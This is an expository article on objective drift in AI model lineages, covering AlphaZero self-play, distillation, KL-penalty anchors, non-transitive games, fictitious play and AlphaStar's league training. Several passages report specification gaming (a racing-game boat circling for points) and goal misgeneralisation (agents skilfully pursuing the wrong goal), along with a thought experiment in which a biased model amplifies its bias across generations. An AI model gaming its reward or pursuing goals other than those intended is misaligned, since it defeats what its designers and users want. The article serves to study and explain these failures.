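# What self-play and league training reveal about objective drift across model generations

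## Objectives, training signals and model generations

Objective drift occurs when a series of AI models gradually departs from what the designers of the first one wanted. It can arise because models now help train other models. A chess program improves by playing copies of itself. A language model writes the examples from which its successor learns, or grades the successor's answers. Each model in such a series, or each saved checkpoint of a single model, is a *generation*, and the whole series is a *lineage*. Later generations may keep the original objective, pursue it more effectively, or move away from it. Researchers have looked for these outcomes in board games, video games, cooperative tasks and language models. Which outcome occurs depends largely on what produces the score that each generation learns from.

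### A program that learns from its own games

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, illustrates the basic method. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it started with random weights and no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. Its neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and a number predicting the game's outcome. A rule of this kind, which maps what an agent observes to what it does, is called a *policy*.

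In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts, the environment returns a numerical reward, and the learning algorithm changes the policy's weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, write the goal as maximising the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. In chess, the reward comes only at the end of the game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

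In *self-play* the opponent is the learner itself or a recent copy of it. AlphaZero chooses the moves for both sides, so the opposition improves as the learner does. Before each move a search routine explores possible continuations, guided by the network's own probabilities and predictions, and returns a revised set of move probabilities. After the game, training lowers the quantity

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a q_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

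Here $z$ is the result of the game, $v$ is the network's prediction of it, $q_a$ and $p_a$ are the probabilities that the search and the network give to move $a$, and $\theta$ is the network's weights. The first term pulls the prediction towards the real result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards the search's, and the third keeps the weights small. The updated network then plays the next games. The network overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, after four hours of training, and the finished version lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish.

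The boundary between model generations is partly a convention. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, generated its training games with the best player so far and replaced that player only when a challenger won by a margin of 55%. AlphaZero dropped this test and continually updated a single network, so its generations are checkpoints of that network.

The middle term of the formula is also the core of *distillation*, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained students on the teacher's full set of probabilities, which carry more information than its top answer. On images of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when trained alone and 74 when also trained to match a larger network, which made 67. They then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they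 corrected a single bias value, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s, so a student can learn more from its teacher than the examples show.

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) contrasts training a student model on fixed teacher answers with giving it the teacher's guidance on text it has written. The chess equivalents would be studying a master's games and having the master comment on one's own, neither of which needs a game result. Pure distillation rewards the student for agreeing with the teacher, even when the teacher is wrong. AlphaZero in effect distils its own search, but it avoids this problem because the predictions that guide the search must also fit the game result $z$.

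### Objective, signal and behaviour

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes the task that designers want done, the proxy they specify so that a system can learn it, and what the system then does. Its examples include a résumé-screening tool at Amazon. The company wanted strong candidates, but the tool learned to favour résumés like those of past hires and marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". In a lineage, the corresponding levels are the *original objective*, the *training signal* (the reward, label or judgement that changes the weights) and the learned behaviour.

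The objective, the training signal and the model's behaviour can all change between generations. Designers sometimes revise the objective on purpose. AlphaGo Zero maximised the probability of winning, while AlphaZero maximised the expected result, counting draws. A deliberate revision like this is not drift, but anyone comparing the two programs needs to know about it. The training signal changes when its source changes. Training is meant to change behaviour and does so at nearly every step, so a change in behaviour is weak evidence of drift.

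$J_0$ denotes how well a policy serves the original objective, and $F_t$ denotes the score that generation $t$'s training signal gives it. A lineage *preserves* the objective if $F_t$ keeps ranking behaviours as $J_0$ does and later generations do about as well on $J_0$ as earlier ones. An experimenter could check this by running every checkpoint through the same test, which no generation can influence, and scoring the same outputs with the old and new signals. Similar test results across generations and matching scores from the signals are evidence of preservation. The lineage *sharpens* the objective if performance on $J_0$ rises, as AlphaZero's did against outside programs. A win over the previous generation is weaker evidence of improvement, since A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

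A lineage *drifts* if $F_t$ moves away from $J_0$, or if the models start to pursue a different objective while $F_t$ stays the same. Drift in the signal shows up when the old and new signals score the same outputs differently and the new scores agree less with the outside standard. The warning sign for both kinds of drift is a score that rises in training while results on the outside test stall or fall.

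*PRAXIS* (2026), a mathematical study of self-improving models, gives a formula for movement of the signal over one step:

$$\delta_t = \sup_{\theta} \lvert F_{t+1}(\theta) - F_t(\theta) \rvert$$

$\delta_t$ is the largest change in score that any setting of the weights would show between one generation's signal and the next. When the signal is the result of a chess game, $\delta_t$ is zero. The total distance from the first signal can be as large as the sum of these changes, so the signal can change a lot over many generations even when every $\delta_t$ looks negligible. *PRAXIS* also finds that when an archive of older training material feeds the signal, the archive has to be controlled separately, in addition to stabilising the model that generates new material.

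Ordinary variation between releases complicates all such measurements. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared trust-benchmark scores across 40 transitions between adjacent generations of open-source chat models. Scores moved up or down by an average of 8 percentage points, and nearly half of the transitions were for the worse. A shift of a few points on one benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a particular training loop has changed a model's objective.

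### Fixed rules and moving judges

AlphaZero scored a checkmate as +1 from its first game through 700,000 training steps. Strategies in such a system can change, and even cycle, while the standard for success stays the same.

Mathematics can have the same property. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) trace misalignment to a gap between what people want from a model and the stand-in that training optimises. They point out that a sound proof checker can close this gap when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, because any proof that passes the check completes the task. A *verifier* is a check on correctness that the model being trained cannot change. A fixed signal rules out drift caused by changes in the signal itself, but a verifier can be fixed and still be incomplete. Code can pass every supplied test and still fail on an untested input, and a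 more capable model can exploit subtler gaps of this sort.

The situation changes when a model writes, grades or filters what its successor learns from. A *judge* is a model whose assessments serve as the training signal. If the judge belongs to the lineage, training it changes the standard for the next round. In a research agenda from the time of GPT-4, Quintin Pope describes a case in which a first model cleans up human text, in part by deleting passages it rates as factually implausible. If this model is slightly biased against some group of people, it deletes favourable passages about that group a little more often than hostile ones. The second model learns from the result, has a stronger bias, and does the next round of cleaning.

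The bias compounds over rounds. If each round keeps hostile passages 10% more often than favourable ones, the ratio of hostile to favourable passages grows by a factor of $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6, after ten rounds. This assumes a constant bias, whereas in Pope's case the bias grows. Pope argues that behaviour comes mostly from data and that most algorithmic improvements so far have favoured no particular values, and therefore considers such changes in data riskier than changes in architecture or training algorithm. The case is a thought experiment and does not establish how fast real model lineages drift, but no step in it requires an attacker or a careless designer.

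### The penalty for leaving a reference model

Developers often try to hold a lineage in place with an *anchor*, something fixed outside it that ties later generations to the start. Human data and verifiers can do this job. Another common anchor in language-model training is a frozen copy of an earlier model. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, give the usual objective, which for a prompt $x$ and answers $y$ is to maximise

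$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

$R$ is the reward, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the frozen reference. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two models' answers are, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that distance. The penalty on an answer grows as the model in training makes it more likely relative to the reference.

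*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says the solution "tilts" the reference policy towards high-reward answers: it multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{R(y)/\beta}$, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reference policy gives an answer once in a thousand tries, and that answer earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. The ideal trained model gives that answer about 96% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$, but less than 1% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$. A weak penalty thus permits a near-total change of behaviour. The penalty also serves to keep the model close to the kinds of answer that a learned reward model was trained on, where its scores are more trustworthy.

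Several things can loosen the anchor in practice. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes periodically resetting $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to a recent snapshot of the model in training, which lets learning continue but removes the penalty for distance already covered. It also cites other work that argues for dropping the penalty. Code can also fail to apply the penalty as the formula specifies. Shah and colleagues examined implementations that place a simple estimate of the KL divergence directly in the training loss. Averaging $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the model's own samples gives the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. The expected gradient of the estimate is therefore zero, so on average such a run has no anchor, whatever its value of $\beta$.

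KL divergence can also be used to measure drift. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compared two training conditions over five iterations, and both raised the pass rate on training problems. In one condition, an auxiliary objective moved the model about 34 times further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, and its score on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, fell. However, KL divergence measures only the size of a change, not its direction. AlphaZero had to move very far from its random first generation to play chess well, and a change in a model's behavior on one prompt in ten thousand would barely affect the measurement.

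### Drift, lost skill and first-generation mistakes

Suppose a lineage of chess programs starts losing to outside opponents. Later generations may have lost the skill to handle certain positions. Their objective may have shifted from winning to something else. Or the first generation may already have learned the wrong objective, and the fault has only now become visible.

Faults of the last kind include *specification gaming*, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Rudner and Toner retell a well-known case in which a boat in a racing game learned to circle a harbour collecting points instead of finishing the race. If a tenth generation circled more efficiently than the first, the lineage would have become better at optimising a bad signal. Only comparing the first generation's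 behaviour with what the designers intended can reveal that.

A correct signal can also teach a wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert who knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and accumulated negative reward, which was a failure of goal. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck because it lacked the skill to cope. They distinguish the two kinds of failure by checking whether brief tuning brings out the missing ability. If it does, the model already had the skill and was applying it to something else.

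Another of their experiments closely resembles drift. An agent earned reward for chopping trees, which regrew faster when more of them were left standing. While the agent was unskilled, every improvement in chopping raised its reward, so its behaviour fitted "chop as fast as possible" just as well as "chop sustainably". Once it became competent, it felled nearly all the trees, and its reward collapsed and stayed low for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. The reward rule never changed, but the agent's greater skill exposed an ambiguity between the two goals that had been there from the start.

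It matters whether an agent fails through incompetence or because it has a wrong goal, since the remedies conflict. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that a better internal model of the world would help an incompetent agent, but would make one with a wrong goal pursue that goal more competently.

Behaviour alone often cannot show whether a model's goal or its ability has changed. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat behaviour as the product of a goal and a planner, which turns the goal into actions. They prove that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner would produce that behaviour from that goal. A program that loses every game may be a terrible player trying to win or an excellent one trying to lose. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help, because reversing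 both the goal and the planner gives an explanation of similar complexity. The paper is about human preferences, but the result applies to an observer who has only behaviour to go on. Developers have more evidence, because they know the training signal, keep old checkpoints and can retrain a model to see what it can do.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split a model's errors into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. They generally sampled at least 30 answers per question and found that variance made up a larger share of the error the longer models reasoned. High variance is evidence against steady pursuit of a wrong goal. High bias is more ambiguous, because a chess program that falls into the same trap in every game may have learned to seek that position or may never have learned how to escape it.

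## Why self-play can go in circles

Self-play rests on a single comparison, between a new policy and the policy it grew out of. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, write it as a short loop:

1. Freeze a copy of the current policy $v_t$ as the opponent.
2. Train until the learner becomes a policy $v_{t+1}$ that beats $v_t$.
3. Make $v_{t+1}$ the new opponent and repeat.

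Self-play has a clear advantage over training against a fixed opponent because it keeps the two sides close in strength. Against a much weaker opponent, a learner wins nearly every game whatever it changes, so the results carry almost no information about which changes help.

However, no step in the loop checks $v_{t+1}$ against any ancestor except its parent. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that the loop therefore assumes transitivity, meaning that a policy that beats its parent also beats its grandparent and every earlier ancestor. In rock-paper-scissors, this assumption fails by the third generation, because paper beats rock and scissors beats paper, but scissors loses to rock. This is an example of *non-transitivity*.

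### Skill and cycles in one formula

Let $\phi(v,w)$ be the result of policy $v$ against policy $w$: positive if $v$ tends to win, negative if it tends to lose. It could be $v$'s probability of winning minus one half. In a *symmetric zero-sum game*, both players choose from the same set of policies and one player's gain is the other's loss, so $\phi(v,w) = -\phi(w,v)$. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of this kind splits into two parts:

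$$\phi(v,w) = \underbrace{f(v) - f(w)}_{\text{transitive}} + \underbrace{c(v,w)}_{\text{cyclic}}$$

Here $f(v)$ is $v$'s average result against all possible opponents, which works as a skill rating, and $c(v,w)$ is the cyclic part, which the ratings don't explain. For each $v$, the cyclic part averages to zero over all opponents, so a policy that gains from it in some match-ups must lose from it in others. The averages depend on how common each opponent is, so the same game can have a different $f$ and $c$ for different populations of players.

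Suppose that each generation of a lineage gains 0.1 in skill and also switches hands, from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Having the winning hand is worth 0.5. Every generation then beats its parent by 0.6, of which 0.1 comes from skill and 0.5 from the hand. Generation 1, which plays rock, has these results against some of its descendants:

| Opponent | Opponent's hand | From skill | From hand | Generation 1's result |
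|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 2 | Paper | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Generation 3 | Scissors | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Generation 6 | Scissors | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Generation 9 | Scissors | −0.8 | +0.5 | −0.3 |

The lineage is improving, but generation 3 still loses to generation 1 in a direct match. At this rate, every generation from the third onwards loses to the generation two before it and to no other ancestor. If each generation gained more than 0.25 in skill, it would beat all its ancestors, and a table of wins and losses would show no cycle. If the gain were only 0.01, a generation late in the lineage would lose to 16 of its ancestors, the oldest 47 generations back. Cycles can therefore appear late in training, when skill gains have slowed.

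### A game with no skill in it

Balduzzi and colleagues also describe a game that has only the cyclic part. In the *disc game*, each policy is a point $(v_1, v_2)$ in a disc, and

$$\phi(v,w) = v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1$$

Each policy is a point in the plane, and the payoff to $v$ against $w$ is the product of their distances from the centre, multiplied by the sine of the angle from $v$ to $w$. A policy therefore beats any opponent less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to any opponent less than half a turn clockwise. Three policies spaced evenly around the centre form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, in which each beats one of the other two and loses to the other.

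If each generation in a lineage sits on the edge of a disc of radius 1, 30 degrees clockwise of its parent, it beats its parent by 0.5. Generation 4 beats generation 1 by the maximum of 1, generation 7 ties with it, and generation 8 loses to it by 0.5. Generation 13 is back at generation 1's position. Each of the first six generations beats all its predecessors, so a developer who stopped at generation 6 would see no sign of a problem.

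Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) prove a general version of this in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. The game among a set of players is fully cyclic if the smallest convex shape containing all their points also contains the centre of the disc, and fully transitive if it does not. Whether a set of checkpoints looks transitive therefore depends partly on which checkpoints it includes.

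Balduzzi and colleagues tested self-play on Colonel Blotto, in which each player spreads 10 coins over three areas and tries to win the most areas, and on a related continuous game. Both games have strong cycles. Self-play did worse than three methods that train against mixtures of stored policies, partly because it returns only its last policy, which lacked some strengths of earlier generations. When the researchers kept every generation and judged them as a group, self-play was still worst in the continuous game, though by less, and in Blotto it slightly overtook two of the other methods.

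### Exploitability and the limits of Elo

If beating the previous generation is a poor measure of progress, a better one is how badly a policy can lose. The *exploitability* of a policy $v$ is

$$\mathrm{Expl}(v) = \max_{w} \phi(w, v)$$

The policy $w$ that reaches this maximum is a *best response* to $v$. With a win worth 1, a player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper beats it every time. A player who chooses each hand with equal probability has an exploitability of 0. When both players adopt policies with zero exploitability, they are in a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither can gain by changing policy alone. In the disc game, the equilibrium is the centre, which ties with every policy. During self-play, a policy improves fastest against its own copy by moving at right angles to the line from the centre. Each small step therefore carries it around the centre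 and slightly outwards, where it is more exploitable.

Developers more often report Elo ratings. The Elo system gives each player $i$ a rating $u_i$ and predicts, up to a choice of scale, that $i$ beats $j$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)})$. This rating can rise while exploitability stays the same. For example, suppose a pool has ten opponents, and six always play rock, two always play paper and two always play scissors. Counting a draw as half a win, a lineage that moves from scissors to rock to paper scores 30%, then 50%, then 70% against this pool. Each generation beats its parent and gets a higher rating, but exploitability remains 1 because each generation always plays the same hand. A player who chooses uniformly at random can't be exploited, yet scores 50% and ranks below paper. The best response to paper is scissors, so the next generation's score falls back to 30%.

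In a non-transitive game, players' Elo rankings depend on who else is in the pool. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that Elo still settles on a single set of ratings in such games, but that these ratings depend on how often each pair of players meets.

Bertrand and colleagues show that Elo can misrank players even when there is no cycle. Suppose player A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. A is the best player because it beats both opponents more often than not, but B collects more points overall (1.40 per round against A's 1.10), and Elo rates B higher. Elo assumes that margins of victory add up along a chain of players, which is a stronger condition than transitivity. Bertrand and colleagues suggest giving each player a second number that measures how consistently the player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones.

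### Playing against the average of the past

In *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed around 1950, each player chooses the best response to the average of everything the other has played so far. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, works out exactly how this proceeds in rock-paper-scissors. Both players make the same choices, so one tally of past moves is enough, and ties between equally good moves go to rock first and then to paper.

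The first choice is rock, and paper is the best reply. After one rock and one paper, paper is still best, because it beats the rock and ties with the paper. After one rock and three papers, scissors takes over. The game continues in runs of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on:

| Rounds played | Latest run | Tally (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
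| 4 | 3 papers | 1, 3, 0 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 5 scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 7 rocks | 8, 3, 5 | 0.19 |
| 25 | 9 papers | 8, 12, 5 | 0.16 |
| 36 | 11 scissors | 8, 12, 16 | 0.11 |

After 900 rounds the tally is 280, 300 and 320, and the exploitability of the average is about 0.02. The average approaches the equilibrium, but the latest policy never does, because it always plays a single hand and so has an exploitability of 1. Runs of the same hand also keep getting longer. After round 900, the policy plays rock 61 times in a row, which someone watching only the latest policy could easily mistake for convergence.

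Averaging the generations of ordinary self-play does not always produce the equilibrium. It does in plain rock-paper-scissors, because the generations play each hand equally often and the equilibrium is one third each. If rock's win over scissors paid double, the equilibrium would be half paper and a quarter each of rock and scissors. Self-play against the latest opponent would still play each hand equally often, and its average would have an exploitability of one third.

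Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages in fictitious play approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Other games have no such general guarantee. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts how Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors in 1964 where fictitious play never reaches equilibrium. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) lists some classes of games where it does. These include games with two actions per player, given a suitable rule for ties, and potential games, in which a single quantity tracks what any player gains by changing action.

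Convergence can also be extremely slow. In rock-paper-scissors, the exploitability of the average shrinks in proportion to $t^{-1/2}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds, and in 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that this rate holds for all zero-sum games. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) refuted the version in which an adversary may decide ties. Wang then built a ten-action game that has no ties after the first move and converges only as $t^{-1/3}$. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, November 2026) proved that for every whole number $k$ from 2 upwards, some game converges as $t^{-1/k}$. Their game for $k = 8$ has 76 actions, and halving the exploitability there takes about 256 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many in rock-paper-scissors.

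These theorems assume exact best responses, which a neural network can only approximate. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual adaptation, *fictitious self-play*, in which the learner trains against past generations drawn at random with equal probability. This makes a policy more robust than training against only the latest copy does, but it requires storing the past generations.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

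Plain self-play nevertheless produced AlphaZero, whose results against outside programs show real progress. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) explain this by suggesting that the strategies of games people enjoy form the shape of a spinning top. Height stands for skill, and width for the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to nearly everything, and losing that often takes some deliberate effort. The middle is wide because mediocre players can use many styles, each with its own counter. The shape narrows again near the top, where style matters less than skill.

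*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* proves a result about how much cycling is possible among strategies of middling skill. It calls a game *$n$-bit communicative* if each player can send the other $n$ bits of information through moves before either a win or a loss becomes impossible. For any such game and any table of wins, draws and losses among $2^n$ players (rounded down), some set of strategies produces exactly that table. Each strategy uses its early moves to spell out an identity number and reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves. It then looks up the required result, and both sides play to bring it about. If the table describes one giant cycle, the strategies therefore form that cycle in the game.

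In Go, each player can place stones on one half of the board in any order, which is enough to signal about 1,000 bits, so Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, or a table of 47 strategies. For ten minutes of the video games StarCraft II or Dota 2, the figure is at least 36,000 bits. The bound doesn't cover cycles that arise without signalling, such as the one in rock-paper-scissors, which scores 0 bits. The strategies in the proof also lose on purpose when given the right signal, which a policy trained to win would have no reason to do. The theorem shows that huge cycles exist, but not whether training runs into them or whether the rest of the spinning top has the proposed shape.

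Czarnecki and colleagues measure the shape with a method called *Nash clustering*. It first finds an equilibrium mixture over all the strategies in a sample. The strategies that appear in the mixture form the first cluster. The method then removes them and repeats the process on the rest until none are left. A cluster's position in this order measures skill, and its size measures non-transitivity. For the first nine generations of the lineage that gained 0.1 in skill each time, the first cluster is generations 7, 8 and 9, the second is 4, 5 and 6, and the third is 1, 2 and 3, so the game is a column with a constant width of three. In a purely transitive game, each cluster contains one strategy.

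Czarnecki and colleagues applied the method to nine cases, including Connect Four, Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and StarCraft II, and found the spinning-top shape in all of them. For each board game, they generated around 1,000 players by running search programs with different depths and random seeds, including some designed to lose. This way of generating players may have contributed to the result. The programs moved at random wherever the search didn't look far enough ahead to choose a move, and the researchers removed duplicates, so deep searches on small boards had less room to differ. The StarCraft II players came from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar, where later agents had trained to beat earlier ones, and the researchers warn that the shape may reflect this training more than the game.

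Several games do not fit the hypothesis. In Blotto the clusters keep growing as skill rises, because a strong player has to randomize over more and more arrangements of the coins. Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, looks similar. The disc game and rock-paper-scissors have no skill axis. These exceptions don't refute the hypothesis, because it is about games that people play for enjoyment, and these are mostly games that theorists invented to study.

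The width of the top determines how many past opponents a learner needs. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that if the training population contains a whole Nash cluster, any new policy that beats every member of the population must belong to a higher cluster. They then simulated learning with populations of different sizes. At each step, they replaced the oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled. Above a critical size, which varied by game, learning reached the best strategies in almost all the top-shaped games. No population size was enough in the disc game, while a purely transitive game needed a population of only one.

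A policy that starts out strong needs less variety in its opponents. Search and imitation of human experts can both provide that strong start. This would explain why AlphaZero, which searches before every move, could train successfully against a single opponent.

### Cycles in human chess

The board-game players in that study were all programs. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human play, using more than a billion games from two chess servers, Lichess for 2013 to 2020 and the Free Internet Chess Server for 2019. From Lichess they sampled 120,000 games a month, or about 1.4 million a year. They grouped players into narrow rating bands, treated each band as one strategy, and averaged the results between every pair of bands across both colours.

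In every year, the size of the Nash clusters and the number of three-way cycles peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700 and fell on either side. In simulations like those of Czarnecki and colleagues, learning converged once the population had 50 members. But the population size needed for convergence did not always match the size of the largest cluster. Sanjaya and colleagues explain that covering one cluster guarantees only that the next policy will be stronger, not that the population will cover the cluster above.

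Cycles are most common at the ratings where most players are, and Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that this may be why so many people get stuck there. But their method may account for part of the pattern. When two rating bands had no games between them, the researchers filled in the result that Elo predicts, and Elo predictions can't form cycles. These gaps are most likely at the extremes of the scale, where there are few players, so the filled-in results may partly explain why fewer cycles appear there. Each band also pools thousands of people with different styles, so a cycle among bands is not the same as a cycle among playing styles.

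Bertrand and colleagues used the records of individual players in 4.7 million Lichess games, each between one player rated at least 2400 and another rated at least 2200. Among pairs who had met more than 80 times, the main component of the results was fully transitive. StarCraft II tournament results were less transitive, even among pairs who had met more than 200 times. The chess finding is compatible with a spinning top, since these players would be near its narrow end, where few cycles are expected. The transitivity also became clearer as the researchers required more games per pair, which suggests that some apparent cycles in thinner data are noise.

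### A fixed objective with a moving opponent

A lineage can circle for any number of generations without drift in the training signal or the models' goal, because a win always earns the same reward and each policy still plays to win. The opponent changes, and so does the value of a given strategy. Paper, for example, earns +1 in a generation that faces rock and −1 in a generation that faces scissors. If the designers wanted a policy that does well against all opponents, beating the latest copy was an imperfect proxy for that from the start, and no later generation made it worse. The lineage circles because its fixed objective rewards only wins against the current opponent. A table of results between all stored generations would reveal the circling, and so would a rating that rises while exploitability stays flat. The fix is to change which opponents the learner plays and keep the reward the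 same.

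## League training and its defence against forgetting

A policy that trains only against its latest copy gets no practice against older strategies and may lose the ability to beat them. Researchers call this *forgetting*. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), about the company's program for the video game StarCraft II, explains how forgetting can reinforce itself. Many of the game's units counter one another as in rock-paper-scissors, and some strategies are easier to improve than others. A learner concentrates on the easier ones and plays the rest less often and less well. The neglected strategies then look weak, so the learner uses them even less.

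DeepMind first tried fictitious self-play, which draws opponents at random from past generations, but this did not produce strong agents. DeepMind then built a *league*, a stored population of current and past agents used as training opponents. Some agents in the league are *exploiters*, which train to find weaknesses in other agents and do not need to be strong overall.

### Who plays whom

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a league that trained twelve agents at once. StarCraft II has three playable races with different units, and each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. Every agent started as a copy of a network trained to imitate human games. At intervals, the system added a frozen copy of an agent's weights to the league as a new player. After 44 days the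 league had almost 900 players.

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | Current main agents and all stored players | Current and past main agents | All stored players |
| System freezes a copy | Every 2 billion steps | After a win rate above 70% against all three main agents, or after 4 billion steps | After a win rate above 70% against every player in the league, or after 2 billion steps |
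| Reset to the imitation network | Never | After every copy | After a copy, with probability 25% |

The main agents are the ones DeepMind wanted to use. They play 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against the whole stored league. The remaining 15% are against past main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters. If there are no such opponents, this share goes to self-play. The 15% share works directly against forgetting, because a main agent that starts losing to an ancestor plays that ancestor more often.

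A main exploiter looks for weaknesses in the main agents. After a reset it would lose nearly every game against them, so it also plays their older copies, especially while it wins less than 20% of the time. It is reset each time a copy of it is stored, so its next attack may take a different form. League exploiters look for strategies that no stored player can beat, even if those strategies would be easy to counter.

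All twelve agents earn +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but the exploiters behave differently because they face different opponents. A main exploiter succeeds if it beats the main agents, even if it loses to every other agent.

### Prioritised matchmaking

If a learner meets all past players equally often, it wastes many games on players that it nearly always beats. AlphaStar instead used *prioritised fictitious self-play*, in which learner $A$ meets stored player $B$ with probability

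$$P(B) = \frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_{C} f(x_C)}, \qquad f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p, \qquad f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1-x)$$

Here $x_B$ is the probability that $A$ beats $B$, and the sum runs over all candidate opponents. Suppose there are three candidates: an old copy the learner beats 95% of the time, a recent copy it beats 60% of the time, and an exploiter it beats 20% of the time.

| Opponent | Learner's win rate | Equal weights | $(1-x)$ | $(1-x)^2$ | $x(1-x)$ |
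|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old copy | 95% | 33.3% | 4.0% | 0.3% | 10.6% |
| Recent copy | 60% | 33.3% | 32.0% | 19.9% | 53.6% |
| Exploiter | 20% | 33.3% | 64.0% | 79.8% | 35.8% |

The default weighting, $(1-x)^p$, where $x$ is the learner's probability of beating an opponent, gives the most weight to the hardest opponents, and more so as $p$ increases. The alternative, $x(1-x)$, gives the most weight to opponents near the learner's own level. AlphaStar used it for main exploiters and for struggling main agents, since a learner gets little information from opponents it almost always loses to or almost always beats.

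The exponent $p$ also determines what the learner optimises. If each update raises the win rate against the sampled opponent, the average update points along $\sum_B (1-x_B)^p \nabla x_B$, the direction that most quickly lowers $\sum_B (1-x_B)^{p+1}$. With $p = 0$, the latter sum is proportional to the average loss rate, which fictitious self-play reduces. As $p$ grows, the worst match-up dominates the sum. Vinyals and colleagues therefore describe the method as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst-case result.

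In the earlier pool of ten rock-paper-scissors players, six always play rock, two always play paper and two always play scissors. With equal weights, the best policy is to play paper every time, which has an exploitability of 1. With weights of $(1-x)^p$ and $p = 1$, counting a draw as half a win, the best mixture is 33% rock, 62% paper and 5% scissors, which has an exploitability of 0.29. Exploitability falls to 0.16 with $p = 2$ and approaches zero as $p$ increases further.

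### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the components in a simplified setting with one map, one race and 10 billion training steps. By default, they used only main agents, which split their games equally between self-play and prioritised opponents. They measured forgetting by the policy's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
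|---|---|---|
| Half self-play, half prioritised | 1540 | About 70% |
| Self-play only | 1519 | 46% |
| Prioritised only | 1273 | About 70% |
| Past players with equal probability | 1143 | About 70% |

Agents trained by self-play alone had Elo ratings almost as high as those trained with the best mixture, so a developer who looked only at ratings would have had little reason to prefer the mixture. But on average, the self-play agents lost more than half their games against the ancestor that beat them most often. Agents trained with the two methods that used only past opponents forgot little but improved slowly. Those trained with the equal mixture learned quickly and also forgot little.

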